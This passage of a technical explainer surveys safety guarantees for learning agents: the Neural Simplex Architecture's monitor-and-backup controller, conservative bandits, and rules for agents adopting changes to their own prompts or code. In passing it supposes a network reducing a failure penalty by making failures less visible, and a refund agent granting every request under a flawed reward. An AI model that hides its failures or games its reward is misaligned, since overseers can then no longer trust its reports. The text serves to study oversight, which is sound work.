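In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stays off after a bad action until a person turns it back on. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture uses a neural network as the complex controller, retrains it, and returns control to it automatically. While the backup controls the real system, the network keeps proposing actions, and a simulation predicts where each would lead. Training heavily penalizes actions that would leave the recoverable set. In the rover experiment, the penalty is 20,000 points, twice the reward for reaching the target. The network regains control once the system is far enough from the boundary, or once a simulation shows that the monitor wouldn't have to intervene again soon.

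The monitor checks every action from every version of the network, so the guarantee holds however badly the retraining goes, which no pre-release test can ensure.

In the rover experiment, the backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. The researchers tested the network before and after this retraining, from 1,000 random starting points and without any protection. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The artificial pancreas experiment started with a deliberately undertrained network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 updates.

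In another experiment, on a simulated inverted pendulum, a network trained on the safe replacement actions instead of its own blocked ones still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When the researchers kept the blocked actions and penalized them, it proposed none. This supports keeping an agent's failures in its training data. The penalty is also harder to avoid than one for reported failures. It depends on where an action would lead, so the network can't reduce it by making failures less visible.

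All of these results come from simulations, and the guarantee assumes that the controllers can observe the full state of the system. It also covers only the harms the engineers have defined, which for the pancreas means blood sugar below 4 mmol/L. The backup turns off the insulin, so the guarantee doesn't cover high blood sugar. The refund agent would need a simulator that could identify which refunds were wrong, and a shop that had one could use it to decide the requests.

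### Conservative bandits

Some learners have no dangerous states to avoid, but their operators still want to limit what experimentation costs. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website without losing more than 10% of its revenue at any point. A bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. Here, one option is the default, with an average reward of μ₀. If μ_{Iₛ} is the average reward of the option chosen in round s, the learner must satisfy

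μ_{I₁} + μ_{I₂} + … + μ_{Iₜ} ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

after every round t. α is the share of the default reward that the company is willing to lose.

Before trying an uncertain option, the learner assumes the lowest plausible average for every option it has tried and for the one it would try next. If the total would still meet the limit, it goes ahead. Otherwise it uses the default, which adds to its reserve for experiments. If the default earns 0.5 on average and α is 0.1, each default round adds 0.05 to the reserve, while a new option that earns nothing would use up 0.45. The learner therefore needs nine default rounds before its first experiment.

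For a chosen δ, the plausible ranges contain the true averages in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, each experiment keeps the total above the limit and each default round adds to the reserve, so the learner never breaks the constraint. The Simplex argument is similar but relies on a model of the system instead of a statistical estimate.

The guarantee slows learning. The extra loss, compared with an ordinary bandit, grows roughly in proportion to the number of options divided by αμ₀, so halving the permitted loss may double the extra loss. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their simulations with α = 0.1, the conservative learner eventually did almost as well as an ordinary one.

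The main guarantee assumes that each option's average reward stays fixed and that the noise is independent. It covers only average rewards, so bad luck could still push the company's actual revenue below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets a stricter limit on the rewards the learner actually receives, for areas such as health care and investment, but assumes that the default option's reward is known and constant. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) allows the default reward to be unknown and lets the operator permit a fixed initial deficit. Its limit, like Wu and colleagues' main one, applies only to averages.

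Wu and colleagues also offer a version for rewards that change arbitrarily, even if someone changes them deliberately. It assumes that the default action always earns the same reward, and its upper bound on lost reward is higher. None of these methods checks whether the reward is right, so with the thumbs-up reward, a conservative bandit would let the refund agent grant every request.

### Conditions for adopting a change

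Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask when an agent can safely adopt a change to its own prompts, code or tools. Such changes usually respond to failures, but fixing these may damage tasks the agent already did well. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent currently fails, and L the amount by which improvements on those tasks raise its overall average reward. If the average reward on the other tasks changes by at most δ, then

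overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

A change is therefore an improvement if L is greater than (1 − Z)δ. For example, if the agent fails 20% of its tasks and δ is 0.05, L must exceed 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Since a fifth of the tasks are failures, the average reward on them must rise by more than 0.2.

An operator can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues subtract a margin for each possible error. Their rule accepts a change only if the remaining gain is positive, and they bound the probability of accepting a harmful one. Each accepted change has to be an improvement, so the guaranteed gains add up over many updates, provided the chances of error at each step sum to a small enough number. A gate that allows a small loss at each update can't guarantee this cumulative gain.

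These results apply to agents whose model weights stay frozen, so they don't directly cover the learning described here. The main results also assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect which tasks it receives, but an overgenerous refund agent would attract more doubtful claims. If the reward differs from what the designer wants by up to ε, the true gain may be as much as 2ε smaller than the measured gain. An average can also hide serious harm. With δ = 0.05, a group making up 5% of the previously successful tasks could go from full reward to none.

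The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of its tasks, δ is 0.05, and the margins for error add up to 0.02. No further change can satisfy the rule, because the largest possible gain is too small to cover the loss the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues' alternative can permit further progress because it uses each change's measured losses instead of the maximum allowed, but proving a smaller gain can require more tests.

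An experiment on data-science coding tasks suggests that a cautious rule may reject many useful changes. A language model proposed 288 changes to a program that solves such tasks, and the rule approved two. When the researchers tested every valid proposal on other tasks, with three runs each, about 95 appeared to meet the target, including both approved ones. These estimates are uncertain, but even if only half of the 95 were real improvements, the rule rejected more than 40 of them.
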